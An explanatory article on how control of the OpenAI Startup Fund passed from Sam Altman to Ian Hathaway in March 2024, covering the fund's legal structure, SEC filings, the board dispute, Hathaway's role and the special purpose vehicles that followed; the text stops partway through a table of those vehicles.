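# The transfer of control of the OpenAI Startup Fund from Sam Altman to Ian Hathaway

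## What the fund is and what the March 2024 filing changed

On 29 March 2024, the firm that manages the OpenAI Startup Fund reported to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that Sam Altman no longer controlled the fund. Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund since 2021, took his place. Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The fund is a venture capital fund, which pools investors' money to buy stakes in young companies, in this case ones that build on artificial intelligence. The news site Axios was the first to publish the change, on 1 April. Reuters followed the same day. Its article, *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its startup fund* (Hu, 2024), reported that Altman "no longer owns or controls the fund".

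Altman had personally been the legal owner of the OpenAI Startup Fund for more than two years, although from outside it looked like OpenAI's investment arm. OpenAI says it always meant the arrangement to be temporary, while critics see the change as a correction made only after the ownership became public. Judging between these accounts takes some knowledge of how venture funds work, because controlling a fund is different from owning shares in a company.

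### How the fund is built

Most venture funds are limited partnerships, made up of limited partners and a general partner. The limited partners supply the money. Each promises a sum, called a commitment, and pays it in instalments when the general partner calls for it. The part not yet called for is "uncalled". Limited partners have no say in running the fund, and in return they can lose no more than they put in. The general partner makes the investment decisions and is liable for the fund's debts. Few people would accept that liability personally, so the general partner is normally a limited liability company, and whoever controls that company controls the fund. A separate management company advises the fund and files its reports with the regulator.

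Nongaap's *OpenAI Startup Fund*, an article in a corporate governance newsletter, names the entities that fill these roles at OpenAI's fund. Much of the article is speculation, but the names come from public filings. Ithildin's *OpenAI Startup Fund SPVs*, an anonymous compilation of such filings, lists the same names and records that all three entities were formed in Delaware in July 2021.

| Role | At the OpenAI Startup Fund | Function |
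|---|---|---|
| Limited partners | Microsoft and other outside investors | Supply the money |
| Partnership | OpenAI Startup Fund I, L.P. (the main fund) | Holds the stakes in startups |
| General partner | OpenAI Startup Fund GP I, LLC | Runs the partnership and answers for its debts |
| Management company | OpenAI Startup Fund Management, LLC | Advises the fund and reports to the SEC |

Altman directed the company that served as the fund's general partner. In May 2023 the fund filed an amended Form D, the notice sent to the SEC after a private sale of interests. According to Nongaap, the form listed Altman's title as "Manager of the General Partner". News reports have described this position more loosely, with terms such as "owner", "general partner" and "named controller".

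The management company matters here mainly because outsiders learned from its reports to the SEC first that Altman controlled the fund and later that he no longer did. Like other investment advisers, it files a Form ADV, in which an adviser tells the SEC who owns and controls it and what funds it manages. Advisers that work only for venture capital funds can claim an exemption from registration, but they still have to file parts of the form. The company has been on file with the SEC since 20 December 2021, according to FINTRX's *OpenAI Startup Fund Management, LLC*, an entry in a commercial database of investment firms. The entry lists the company's owners as one domestic entity and one individual, and Hathaway as its only contact.

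### Where the money came from

Altman announced the $100 million fund in May 2021 at Build, Microsoft's developer conference. He planned large early investments in a small number of companies, probably no more than ten, according to All Global News' *OpenAI's $100m startup fund will make 'big early bets'*. The fund later passed that number, with at least 16 companies in its portfolio while it was still at $100 million, according to Clark's *OpenAI Dangles Perks and Early Access to Win Investments in AI Startups* in The Information.

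Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024), the February article that made Altman's ownership widely known, dates the launch to late 2021. The two dates are compatible because the announcement came in May, the legal entities followed in July, and fundraising began on 29 October, according to the Form D. By May 2023 the fund reported $175 million in total commitments from 14 investors (Ithildin gives the more exact figure of $175.25 million).

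The management company's Form ADV reported that the main fund had 742 beneficial owners as of 30 March 2023, and Nongaap treats the gap between 742 and 14 as suspicious. There may be an innocent explanation: some of the 14 investors could have been pooled vehicles with many members, whom the Form ADV counts and the other form does not. This is a guess, and the names of most of the investors are not public.

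Microsoft was an investor in the main fund. OpenAI was not, according to Quartz, which cites the fund's website. But in September 2026, The CODEW's *Startup Funding Watch* (2026) reported that OpenAI had launched a second venture fund, worth $400 million, and financed it entirely from its own balance sheet.

The second fund is much closer to an ordinary corporate venture fund, in which a company invests its own money in startups, partly for profit and partly to stay near technology it may want to use or buy. Third parties manage some of these funds, which Quartz describes as the traditional arrangement, and the parent company's own staff manage others. In both cases the parent supplies the capital and can replace the people who invest it.

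OpenAI had neither of these holds on the main fund. The fund was most unusual in that neither OpenAI nor its nonprofit owned it. It also had outside limited partners, which Axios notes are unusual but not unique in corporate venture capital. OpenAI's own companies answered to the nonprofit. Fortune (2023), working from a chart of the corporate structure, described a nonprofit with full governance rights over a holding company owned by employees and investors. The fund was outside this structure. It had OpenAI's name and chief executive, and it could offer startups discounts and early access to OpenAI's technology, but OpenAI's board could not direct it through ownership.

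At the launch, Altman distinguished the fund from conventional corporate venture capital, but according to Axios, he called it a "corporate venture fund" on another occasion. The first description fits the legal facts better.

The question of who would keep the fund if Altman left OpenAI briefly became a practical one on 17 November 2023, when the board fired him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a law review article on AI companies by Fan and Nguyen, takes the firing as its starting point. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign, and on 22 November Altman returned as chief executive under a new interim board. An outside law firm then examined the affair and concluded in March 2024 that his conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board that month. He kept the fund throughout, and Axios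 found in February 2024 that he was still its legal owner.

### Control without a share of the profits

OpenAI has consistently said that Altman controlled the fund but had no money in it and no claim on its gains. A person can control a fund without having a financial interest in it, as a hypothetical case shows.

If limited partners put $100 million into a fund and the general partner sells all its investments for $200 million, the limited partners first get their $100 million back, ignoring annual fees. The other $100 million is profit. The fund's agreement usually reserves a share of the profit, often 20%, for the people who run the fund. This share is called carried interest, and at 20% it would be $20 million. The limited partners get the remaining $80 million, for a total of $180 million.

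A person can control the general partner without having invested anything or having a right to carried interest. That person would decide which startups get the $100 million and when to sell, but would be paid nothing if the fund doubled. The $20 million in carried interest would go to whoever holds it under the general partner's internal agreement, typically the investment staff. If the person in control held half of the carried interest, they would earn $10 million, but their legal control would be the same.

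OpenAI's statement on the change, which Quartz reproduces, described the earlier arrangement, under which Altman controlled the fund, as involving "no personal investment or financial interest from Sam". That would mean he had neither invested capital nor carried interest. The claim rests on OpenAI's word, since agreements of this kind are private, and OpenAI did not say who was entitled to the carried interest instead. Even without a financial interest, Altman's control would still have mattered, because he had the final say over where $175 million went. He also had large personal investments in other companies, which his critics raised.

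### What changed on 29 March

The filing changed who controlled the fund's general partner. Inquirer Business' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024), a fuller printing of the Reuters report, states that control moved to Hathaway and that Altman would no longer be a general partner. Neither Reuters nor Axios reported any change among the limited partners. The fund kept its portfolio, which included the legal software company Harvey and the video editor Descript.

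OpenAI's position did not change either. Control passed from Altman to Hathaway, though a headline about OpenAI "removing" Altman's ownership could suggest that the company had taken the fund back. Inquirer Business still described OpenAI as a non-investor after the transfer. For the limited partners, the practical difference was that Hathaway's decisions now bound them instead of Altman's.

Advisers update Form ADV every year within 90 days of the end of their financial year, so the deadline for a firm that follows the calendar year falls in the last days of March. The earlier form listed 742 owners as of 30 March 2023, almost exactly a year before the 2024 filing. The 2024 filing was therefore probably the routine annual update. If so, control passed no later than 29 March and may have passed some weeks earlier.

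### The $325 million figure

The same disclosure gave the fund's gross asset value, which many reports took for a sign of success. Dan Primack of Axios, in an excerpt preserved in the newsletter Ben's Bites, wrote that the fund had reported $175 million in total commitments by May 2023 and "now lists" a gross asset value of more than $325 million. Primack distinguished commitments from gross asset value, but others treated them as the same quantity. McKay, in *Sam Altman Transfers Control of OpenAI Startup Fund to Ian Hathaway*, wrote that the gross asset value "has since grown" to over $325 million, and The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI Startup Fund* described the fund as launching with $175 million and now holding $325 million.

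Commitments are the amounts investors have promised, while gross assets are what the fund has, broadly defined. The instructions to the SEC's *Form ADV* require an adviser calculating the assets it manages to take the market value of everything in a private fund and add any uncalled commitments, without deducting debts. The valuation must be no more than 90 days old, which for this filing means a date between 30 December 2023 and 29 March 2024.

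If the management company valued the fund on this basis, some of the $325 million may have been money that the limited partners had promised and not yet paid. It would be natural to conclude that the apparent gain is partly an illusion, but the arithmetic works out otherwise. Write *C* for total commitments, *K* for the part already called and *A* for the market value of what the fund holds. The reported figure is then

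*G* = *A* + (*C* − *K*), so that *G* − *C* = *A* − *K*.

Uncalled money is counted in both *G* and *C*, so it cancels out when *C* is subtracted from *G*. With *G* at $325 million and *C* at $175 million, the fund's holdings were worth about $150 million more than investors had paid in, however much remained uncalled. The uncalled amount does affect the rate of return. If investors had paid the full $175 million, their money had grown to about 1.9 times its original size. If they had paid only $100 million, the holdings were worth $250 million, or 2.5 times what they had paid.

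New commitments after May 2023 could also shrink the $150 million, because they would raise the gross figure dollar for dollar without any investment having gained value. Such commitments look unlikely, since Ithildin's compilation, which runs to April 2026, still lists the main fund's total as $175.25 million. Borrowing could shrink the $150 million too. Venture funds often draw on a bank line while they wait for limited partners to pay. Because the instructions forbid deducting debts, a $30 million loan held in the fund's account would have added $30 million to its gross assets. The published reports give no figure for the fund's debts.

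A substantial rise in the portfolio's paper value is still the most likely explanation for most of the difference. Stakes in private startups have no market price, and funds commonly value them based on the share price in the latest funding round. The $325 million was therefore an estimate of what the holdings might fetch in early 2024, before deducting any carried interest.

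## Why control moved: OpenAI's account and its critics'

OpenAI first explained the arrangement in February 2024, after Axios found that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally owned the fund. A spokesperson told Axios that OpenAI had wanted to start quickly and that, given the company's structure, the easiest way was "to put it in Sam's name". The spokesperson said the company had always meant this to be temporary. OpenAI might have to re-examine its governance, and should do so before changing the fund, the spokesperson added, but the priority was "to establish a new board first".

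Two weeks later another spokesperson, Steve Sharpe, said that Altman had not put his own money into the fund and would not profit from its gains (Massa and Galpotthawela, 2024, *OpenAI's $86 billion valuation isn't even part of Sam Altman's fortune*). When control passed to Hathaway, OpenAI repeated that the original structure had been temporary and said the change "provides further clarity", in a statement that Quartz reproduced.

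OpenAI's defence is reasonable. In 2021 OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a company with capped profits, which made it an awkward owner for a fund with outside investors. Somebody had to control the general partner, and Altman could do it immediately. If he took no money, the arrangement cost the limited partners nothing. Within weeks of OpenAI having a full board again, control passed to Hathaway, a partner who had worked at the fund from the start.

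Altman gave a further reason in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, he had held the position temporarily "as the only person on the executive team without OpenAI equity", because having anyone else hold it would have caused "adverse tax consequences". OpenAI had not mentioned tax in its 2024 statements. The two reasons are compatible, since speed would explain why OpenAI did not own the fund itself and tax would explain why it chose Altman over another executive. As Lopatto and Field reported his answer, Altman did not say which tax he meant or who would have paid it.

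The tax explanation predates the trial, if a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's reporting is right. According to that summary, TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), OpenAI executives told directors in 2023 that the structure was a temporary tax measure, and later that it had simply been faster. The digest misspells two people's names, so its other details may also be unreliable.

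Critics object mainly to how long the arrangement lasted. The need to move quickly might justify a shortcut in 2021, but Altman still controlled the fund more than two years later. OpenAI also passed up an obvious chance to change the structure in May 2023, when the fund reported that its commitments had grown to $175 million and again named Altman as the general partner's manager.

Axios called the delay a significant risk and asked whether Altman could have kept the fund if OpenAI had not rehired him, and whether any contract would have stopped him. OpenAI did not answer the second question. Without such a contract, he probably could have kept the fund, because losing a job at OpenAI does not by itself end a person's control of a separate company. OpenAI could have withdrawn its name and technology, and the limited partners may have had a right to replace the general partner, as many fund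 agreements provide. Either step could have led to a long dispute over a fund that held stakes in many of OpenAI's customers.

### Whether Altman stood to gain

Massa and Galpotthawela also reported that regulatory filings showed Altman owning more than 75% of the fund. That figure does not measure what Altman stood to gain, so it does not necessarily contradict Sharpe's statement that Altman would gain nothing.

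The figure for Altman's ownership almost certainly comes from the management company's Form ADV, which lists each owner's stake as a percentage band. The highest band is "75% or more", so Altman's entry could have meant anything from 75% to 100%. That stake was in the management company, not in the partnership that held the $175 million.

For a limited liability company, the bands depend on how much of the company's own capital a person contributed or would receive if the company closed. A management company needs little capital. It relies on an annual fee from the fund, often about 2% of commitments, and spends much of the fee on salaries and other costs.

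If the fund paid 2% of $175 million, or $3.5 million a year, and the management company spent $3 million, an owner with a 75% share of the profits would be entitled to $375,000 of the remaining $500,000. But Delaware law lets the members of such a company divide votes and profits almost however they like. Their agreement could give Altman control and someone else the whole surplus, and the general partner's agreement could do the same with carried interest. He could then appear on the SEC's form as the owner of more than 75% without receiving any of the surplus or carried interest.

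The general partner's operating agreement, with any amendments and side letters, would be the best proof because it determines who receives the carried interest. The management company's agreement would show who receives the fees. Tax records could then confirm that Altman had received no income from either company. Form ADV is not enough, because it does not require an adviser to state how its members share profits.

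Altman testified under oath that he had never received any money from the fund, Lopatto and Field reported. The oath makes this better evidence than a press statement, but someone with a full claim to future profits could truthfully have said the same. Startups usually take years to sell or go public, so a fund that began investing in 2021 might have paid no carried interest by March 2024. Sharpe ruled out future profits as well, but in a statement to journalists.

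Hagey's reporting partly supports OpenAI's account. According to TBPN Digest's summary, Altman received neither fees nor carried interest. This claim is more credible because the rest of Hagey's account is unflattering to him. It seems likely that he had no direct financial interest in the fund.

### What the board knew

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, was one of the directors who fired Altman. In an interview on *The TED AI Show*, published on 28 May 2024, she accused him of withholding information from the board for years and sometimes lying to it. She said, for example, that Altman had not told directors he owned the fund, while claiming to be an independent board member with no financial interest in OpenAI. Fortune (2024) included this among her most eye-catching allegations, alongside her claim that the board had no warning of ChatGPT's release.

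Toner gave a fuller account in a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit. Heath (2026), in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, published extracts after the court unsealed it. Adam D'Angelo, a fellow director who runs Quora, had been at a dinner where founders and investors asked him how the fund was structured and whether it conflicted with the interests of OpenAI's investors. He then emailed the board, including Altman, to find out. In the exchange that followed, the directors learned that Altman owned the fund.

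The directors first worried about fairness. Toner testified that OpenAI was contributing to the fund and giving engineering help to its startups, and that the benefit might not come back to OpenAI's investors. The directors became concerned about disclosure after they learned that Altman had "a financial stake in the fund".

OpenAI denies that Altman had any financial interest in the fund. Toner may have mistaken legal ownership for a financial interest, an easy mistake when the filings listed him as owning more than 75%. The distinction matters to her charge that Altman wrongly presented himself as independent, because in her deposition she defined an independent director as one with no financial interest in OpenAI. If he could not profit from the fund, owning it did not make that description false. Even if he could, his stake would have been in other companies, though it would have given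 him a reason to offer them early access and help from OpenAI's engineers.

The phrase "no financial interest" is also ambiguous. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* interprets Toner as meaning direct financial interests, because Altman was widely known as an active investor with many indirect ones.

Toner's other charge, that Altman did not tell the board he owned the fund, does not depend on money. It is supported by *The Optimist* (2025), a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Hagey, who interviewed dozens of people involved in the firing. According to Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, which summarises an extract, a director learned of the problem by chance at a dinner in the summer of 2023, and the board needed months to establish that Altman owned the fund. In TBPN Digest's version, the director overheard a mention of the fund at the dinner. These accounts may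 not be independent of Toner's, since she or D'Angelo could have been among Hagey's sources.

Altman's name was on the fund's May 2023 notice to the SEC, which anyone could look up. But directors would have had little reason to check who owned a fund named after their own company, and Altman, who sat on the board with them, could have told them.

OpenAI's replies have mostly addressed other matters. In December 2023 a spokeswoman told Fortune (2023) that Altman "maintains transparency with the board about his occasional investments" and follows a process for managing conflicts, but she was describing his investing in general. The following April, OpenAI pointed to the outside investigation of the firing, which it said had found no wrongdoing by Altman over product safety or the company's finances, according to NDTV, which carried the Reuters report. That finding does not cover whether he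 had told directors about the fund. At the trial Altman said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings" with the board. Neither he nor OpenAI claimed in these replies that the directors had known from the beginning, so Toner's account of how they found out is largely unanswered.

How much the fund contributed to the firing is less clear. In a deposition that Heath also quotes, Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, confirmed six incidents behind the decision. They concerned safety reviews, the release of ChatGPT and Altman's dealings with the board, and the fund was not among them. However, the lawyer put each incident to McCauley as a question, so the list may reflect what the lawyer chose to ask. In a passage that Nongaap quotes, The New York Times had earlier reported that some directors feared Altman was using the fund to avoid accountability to the nonprofit. The fund was probably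 one of several grievances.

Musk's lawsuit, which mainly claimed that OpenAI had abandoned the nonprofit mission he had funded, did not resolve the matter. The defendants included eleven of the fund's entities, which OpenAI (2025) listed in its formal answer: the management company, the main fund and its general partner, and four special purpose vehicles (separate entities that pool money, usually for a single investment), each with a general partner.

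Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers attacked Altman over conflicts of interest, highlighting OpenAI's dealings with three companies in which he has a stake: the payments company Stripe, the chipmaker Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. On 18 May 2026 the advisory jury sided with OpenAI. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The verdict concerned the nonprofit mission and made no finding about what Altman told the board in 2021.

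### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 | The board fires Altman |
| 22 November 2023 | Altman returns as chief executive under an interim board |
| 15 February 2024 | Axios reports that he owns the fund, and OpenAI replies that a new board must come first |
| 29 February 2024 | Musk sues OpenAI and Altman for the first time |
| 1 March 2024 | Bloomberg reports the 75% entry and OpenAI's denial that he would profit |
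| 8 March 2024 | OpenAI appoints three new directors and returns Altman to the board |
| 29 March 2024 | The management company reports to the SEC that Hathaway has control |

The filing came six weeks after the Axios report and three weeks after the new directors were named. OpenAI had told Axios that it would deal with the board before the fund, and it did. This is weak evidence for OpenAI's account, because the company described the plan after a reporter had asked about the fund. The dates would be the same if the question had prompted the plan.

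The dates are not strong evidence for the critics' account either. The transfer came after the publicity, but it also came after the new board, and the management company's annual report was probably due at the end of March in any case. OpenAI could have decided on the change in December and still made the same filing on the same day. Hathaway's signature on a Form D in February 2024 is equally consistent with a handover already under way and an ordinary division of work.

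OpenAI faced pressure from its own directors as well as from publicity. They had objected to the arrangement in 2023, and D'Angelo, who had raised the question, stayed on the interim board after the others who voted to fire Altman had left. The transfer may have been a correction that began inside the company before any reporter asked about the arrangement.

If Hagey's account is right, executives were already calling the structure temporary in 2023, months before the Axios report. This is the best available evidence that OpenAI did not make up the explanation for the press, but the executives offered it only after a director had started asking questions. Showing what OpenAI intended in 2021 would require a document from that time, such as a letter to the limited partners or an agreement with a date for Altman to step down.

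OpenAI's explanation does not make clear why the transfer had to wait for new directors. The board had no legal power over the fund, so Altman could have handed the general partner to Hathaway before new directors joined, although the limited partners may have had to agree. Waiting would make sense if OpenAI was considering taking over the fund itself, which its board would have had to approve, or if it wanted people other than Altman to decide a matter in which he was personally involved. But OpenAI ended up with a solution that had been open to Altman since 2021, when Hathaway joined the fund.

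### The Vespers filing

The day after the management company's filing, Business Insider reported that a document filed with California's Secretary of State on 3 April 2023 had named a company called Vespers Inc. as manager of the fund's general partner, and a Jacob Vespers as its chief executive. Vespers Inc. had been formed on the day the document was filed. A month later, it gave its address as a unit in an affordable housing complex in Santa Ana and described its business as "Assistive Intelligence Services", according to Nongaap, whose newsletter drew attention to the documents.

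OpenAI told Business Insider that Vespers "does not exist" and that the documents were "fabricated" (Techmeme, *Filings from 2023 list Jacob Vespers as OpenAI Startup Fund's manager*, 2024). Best of AI's summary of the article, *A seemingly fake person was running OpenAI's $175 million startup fund* (2024), says the company learned of the filing from a journalist in July 2023 and had not reported it to any authority. In August, OpenAI filed a new document that removed Vespers and named no manager. An executive at the company that runs the housing complex knew of no businesses operating there.

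Nongaap suspects that Vespers Inc. was a front company through which Altman or others could make transactions anonymously. No transaction by Vespers on the fund's behalf has come to light, and Nongaap concedes that the whole theory may be a "hallucination". OpenAI's simpler explanation is that a stranger could have submitted the document. Nongaap itself points out that many states do little to check who signs a business filing. A false entry in a state register would not have given that stranger any power over the fund. On 24 May 2023, while California's records still listed Vespers, the fund's own notice to the SEC named Altman as the general partner's manager.

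Nongaap also relies on a June 2023 class action alleging that the main fund provided initial funding for OpenAI's for-profit arm, OpenAI L.P. The fund could not have done so, because OpenAI L.P. dates from September 2018, according to OpenAI's answer to Musk, nearly three years before the fund existed.

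## Ian Hathaway's background and his role before and after the change

Ian Hathaway had worked at the fund for more than two and a half years when he took control of it. If he was already choosing its investments, the transfer mainly made his existing role official, but if Altman was choosing them, it gave Hathaway real new power. The evidence suggests that Hathaway did much of the work before the transfer, but that Altman could overrule him.

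### From Haystack to the fund

Hathaway came to OpenAI from Haystack, a Palo Alto venture capital firm that Semil Shah founded in 2013. According to his profile on Zonebourse, a financial data site, he studied at Duke University, worked at Haystack as a senior associate from 2018 and joined OpenAI's fund in July 2021. His profile on NFX Signal, a networking site for founders and investors, lists 2017 as his start year at Haystack.

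The fund's legal entities date from the same month, so Hathaway was there from the start, as OpenAI says. The move was also a promotion. Senior associates usually find and research startups, while partners decide which ones to back, so he had probably never made the final decision on a fund's investments before.

Other profiles describe a more varied career. VC Sheet's *Ian Hathaway* describes him as an economist and founder who co-wrote *The Startup Community Way*, a book about how local startup communities develop. Ithildin links him to another fund business, FOVC, and lists him as a venture partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

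No first-hand source confirms these details, and the profiles may have merged two people with the same name. The book came out in 2020, when the Hathaway who later joined OpenAI's fund was a senior associate at Haystack, an unlikely job for an established economist. The FOVC link would matter most if true, because someone who controlled two funds would have to decide which one got a promising deal.

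### Converge

Before the transfer, Hathaway oversaw Converge, the fund's accelerator, according to McKay. An accelerator is a short programme that gives young startups money, advice and contacts. Converge's first round began in December 2022 and lasted five weeks. Each startup received $1 million from the fund in exchange for equity, and also got workshops and early access to OpenAI's models, according to Marketing AI Institute's *Why OpenAI Is Funding AI Startups with $1 Million Equity Investments*.

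A year later the fund invited applications for a second round, Converge 2, which again offered $1 million to each participating startup. OpenAI's announcement, which Nairametrics (2023) quotes, was aimed at "exceptional engineers, designers, researchers, and product builders". VentureBeat reported that applicants needed no experience with AI and did not have to use OpenAI's products, and that the programme would take no more than six hours a week.

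Converge 2 had room for 10 to 15 founding teams and was due to run from 11 March to 19 April 2024, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI's Converge 2 has opened its application period*. The 29 March filing came on the last day of the third week. The change probably made little difference to the founders taking part.

The Converge accelerator accounted for most of the companies in the fund's early portfolio but little of its money. Of the 16 or more companies that Clark counted shortly after the first round began, 10 had come through Converge. The fund had invested $1 million in each, or $10 million in total. A second round of 10 to 15 teams would bring the total to $20 million to $25 million, or 11% to 14% of the $175 million investors had committed. Running Converge therefore gave Hathaway a large part in choosing companies, but the fund's biggest investment decisions were made outside the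 program.

### The larger investments

Hathaway also worked on larger deals. Quartz reported that he led the investments in Harvey and the language-learning app Speak. The Decoder also listed the code editor Cursor and Ambience Healthcare, which makes software for writing medical notes.

Harvey raised $5 million in November 2022 in a seed round, usually a startup's first sizeable fundraising, according to the Signal profile. Speak raised $27 million the same month in a Series B, a later round for a company that already has a working product. Both sums cover all investors in the round, so the fund may have contributed only part of each.

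Investors use "led" in two senses. A fund leads a round when it negotiates the price and usually puts in the most money. A partner leads an investment within a fund by finding the company, studying it and arguing for the deal. The reports on Hathaway use the second sense, so they don't show who approved the deal. At many venture firms, a partner needs the agreement of colleagues or a senior partner to invest.

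Reuters reported that Altman "made investment decisions" for the fund, but Hathaway could still have led the deals. For example, Hathaway could have brought Harvey to the fund and negotiated the terms before Altman approved the investment. Altman could also have left such decisions to Hathaway and used his authority only occasionally. No public record, such as minutes or an approval policy, shows which arrangement was normal.

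The accounts of Hathaway's work mostly date from after the transfer and probably come from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting him as the natural successor. According to The Decoder, he had co-managed the fund since 2021. But the fund's first Form D, from that year, named only Altman, according to *OpenAI Startup Fund*, an entry in VC Beast's directory of venture funds. The form is meant to list executive officers, directors and promoters, including people who do equivalent jobs under other titles. Hathaway had already joined, so whoever prepared the form apparently did not consider him one of the people in charge.

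The fund had a small staff. Nongaap found that the management company's retirement plan had five participants, compared with 235 in the plan of OpenAI's main operating company at the time. The number is only a rough guide to staffing, because such plans can leave out new employees and include former ones. But with so few people, a full-time partner would have handled much of the daily work, especially while Altman controlled the fund and also ran OpenAI.

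### The search for an established investor

In 2023, Clark's *Who Could Lead OpenAI's VC Fund?*, a column in The Information, reported that OpenAI was looking for "a seasoned venture capitalist or two" to take over running the fund. OpenAI's representatives had told several investors that the company would soon start raising a second, far larger fund. Nongaap dates the column to the second quarter of that year.

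Clark expected OpenAI to have trouble hiring from firms such as Sequoia Capital. Partners there receive much of their pay as carried interest, which may take years to arrive, and they hesitate to leave before it does. Clark guessed that Altman would instead recruit someone he already knew, either a solo investor or a former colleague from Y Combinator, the startup accelerator he once ran.

The search is the best evidence that Hathaway was not already running the fund unofficially. He had been a partner for almost two years, and OpenAI still wanted a more experienced investor above or beside him. Clark also assumed that Altman would do the recruiting, which suggests that the fund's leader was Altman's to choose.

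The search also gives some support to OpenAI's claim that Altman's control was temporary. If Nongaap's date is right, the company was trying to recruit a new leader months before Axios reported on the fund's ownership, and perhaps before the directors learned of it that summer. However, the new leader could have chosen investments while Altman kept legal control, and Clark reported no plan for Altman to give it up.

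It is unclear why OpenAI ended up with Hathaway. The company may have failed to attract anyone else, dropped the search when the planned second fund did not follow, or decided that Hathaway had proved himself. He was the simplest choice, since he knew the portfolio and did not have to give up unpaid profits at another firm.

### The form of 2 February 2024

Hathaway took formal control of a smaller vehicle before he took over the main fund. OpenAI Startup Fund SPV I, the fund's first special purpose vehicle, filed Form D on 2 February 2024, according to the SEC's *Form D* (2024) index page. This was 13 days before Axios revealed Altman's ownership and eight weeks before the management company reported the transfer. According to Ithildin, Hathaway signed the form as "Managing Member of the General Partner", and Altman's name was not on it.

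Hathaway's title of managing member is better evidence of control than his signature on the Form D, because a company can authorise almost anyone to sign the form. A managing member owns part of the limited liability company he runs, whereas a manager may not own any of it. If the title was accurate, Hathaway personally controlled the $10 million vehicle, much as Altman controlled the main fund.

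For the later vehicles, Ithildin lists him as "Manager of the Managing Member of the General Partner", which means that he ran a company that owned a share of the general partner. He still had control, but through one more company.

The vehicle and its general partner dated from 5 December 2023, less than two weeks after Altman returned to OpenAI. Ithildin infers that the new vehicles were part of a post-firing reorganisation that probably included removing Altman from direct management of the fund. The timing gives this some support, but venture funds often set up such vehicles to put more money into a company than the main fund has available. OpenAI's fund had been investing for two years and could have done so for the same reason.

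The choice of Hathaway is harder to explain as routine. Altman still controlled the main fund, so the simplest course would have been to give him the same role in the new vehicle, but by early February someone had chosen Hathaway instead. A new vehicle was also an easy place to start moving control, because its investors could accept Hathaway when they joined, while a change at the main fund might have needed the consent of existing limited partners. The form therefore makes it more likely that OpenAI was already moving control away from Altman before the Axios report, although it does not show that anyone had decided to hand over the main fund by then.

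### What the transfer changed in practice

Hathaway had run Converge and led several of the fund's main investments before the transfer, which gave him control of the general partner as well. Much of his daily work probably stayed the same. *OpenAI Startup Fund Raises $15M* (2024), an article on the technology site Voicebot, described him that April as the fund's manager and only partner.

The transfer gave Hathaway the final say if he and Altman disagreed about an investment. If Hathaway wanted to invest $5 million in a startup, Altman could have stopped the deal before the transfer, but afterwards he could only advise against it. The change matters even more for an investment that Altman wanted and Hathaway did not, such as one in a company where Altman held a personal stake. Altman could previously have ordered it himself, but now he needed Hathaway's agreement. The transfer therefore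 addressed a type of conflict of interest that had worried critics, as well as correcting the paperwork.

The transfer did not make the fund independent of OpenAI. Hathaway's NFX Signal profile lists OpenAI as his employer, and Everything Startups' *OpenAI Startup Fund*, an entry in another directory of venture funds, gives an OpenAI email address for him, although Voicebot called the fund "separately managed". The February form gave the vehicle's address as 3180 18th Street in San Francisco, which Nongaap identifies as OpenAI's address. Hathaway also depended on OpenAI for the discounts and early access that made the fund attractive to startups. He would have had good reason to listen to the company's chief executive, even without a legal duty to obey him.

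The transfer did not give OpenAI legal control of the fund. If OpenAI dismissed Hathaway, he could in principle keep control of it, as Altman could have, but the practical risk is smaller because Hathaway has less influence over OpenAI's staff and investors than Altman did.

### Hathaway's position in late 2026

Hathaway still appears to hold the post. According to VC Beast, an August 2026 filing for the second fund, which OpenAI financed itself, named him as general partner. Everything Startups still listed him as a partner in late November, though directories can be slow to record departures.

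Everything Startups also writes that OpenAI was reportedly looking for an experienced venture capitalist to lead the second fund. The description closely matches Clark's 2023 report, so the directory may have applied that older report to the second fund. If the search is new, Hathaway could be running the fund only until OpenAI finds someone else.

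## What the fund did under Hathaway

Two investors contributed $15 million on or around 19 April 2024, three weeks after the March filing, according to a TechCrunch report that the futurist website Lifeboat partly reprinted. The money went into a special purpose vehicle (SPV), not the main fund. By August 2025 Hathaway had signed SEC notices for six of these vehicles, and the sums that Ithildin lists for them add up to $129.2 million. Only $10 million of that came before the transfer. The remaining $119 million is about two-thirds of what investors had committed to the main fund.

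### Why the fund used separate vehicles

A venture fund has a fixed amount to invest, and its agreement often limits how much can go into any one company. The limit can become a problem when a startup does well. Suppose the fund owns 5% of a startup that wants to sell $200 million of new shares. Early investors often have the right to buy enough new shares to keep their percentage, which here would cost $10 million.

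If the main fund cannot spare the $10 million, the general partner can raise it separately through an SPV. The SPV's investors then own part of that startup and nothing else in the portfolio. If the startup fails, they bear the loss on the extra $10 million, and the main fund loses only what it had already invested. *OpenAI Startup Fund Raises $15M* reports that funds also use SPVs for investments that do not quite fit the main fund's strategy.

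OpenAI described a broader purpose for the fifth vehicle, the largest at the time. A spokesman said it would "support a variety of existing portfolio companies" and make new investments, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI Startup Fund raises $44M in its largest SPV yet* (2024). Investors in a typical SPV know which company they are buying into, but these investors left at least some of the choices to Hathaway, much as they would with the manager of a small venture fund.

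The spokesman also said SPVs "allow us to allocate capital", although OpenAI maintained it was not an investor in the fund. The wording suggests that OpenAI's staff still thought of the fund as part of the company eight months after Hathaway took control.

Ithildin records that all six vehicles accept only "qualified purchasers", a legal category for wealthy investors. An individual generally needs at least $5 million in investments to qualify. The investors' names are not public.

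### How much the vehicles raised

| Vehicle | First notice to the SEC | Sum first reported | Latest sum | Known investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPV I | February 2024 | $10 million | $10 million | Number unknown |
| SPV II | April 2024 | $15 million | $25 million | Two at first |
| SPV III | May 2024 | $5 million | $5 million | Two |
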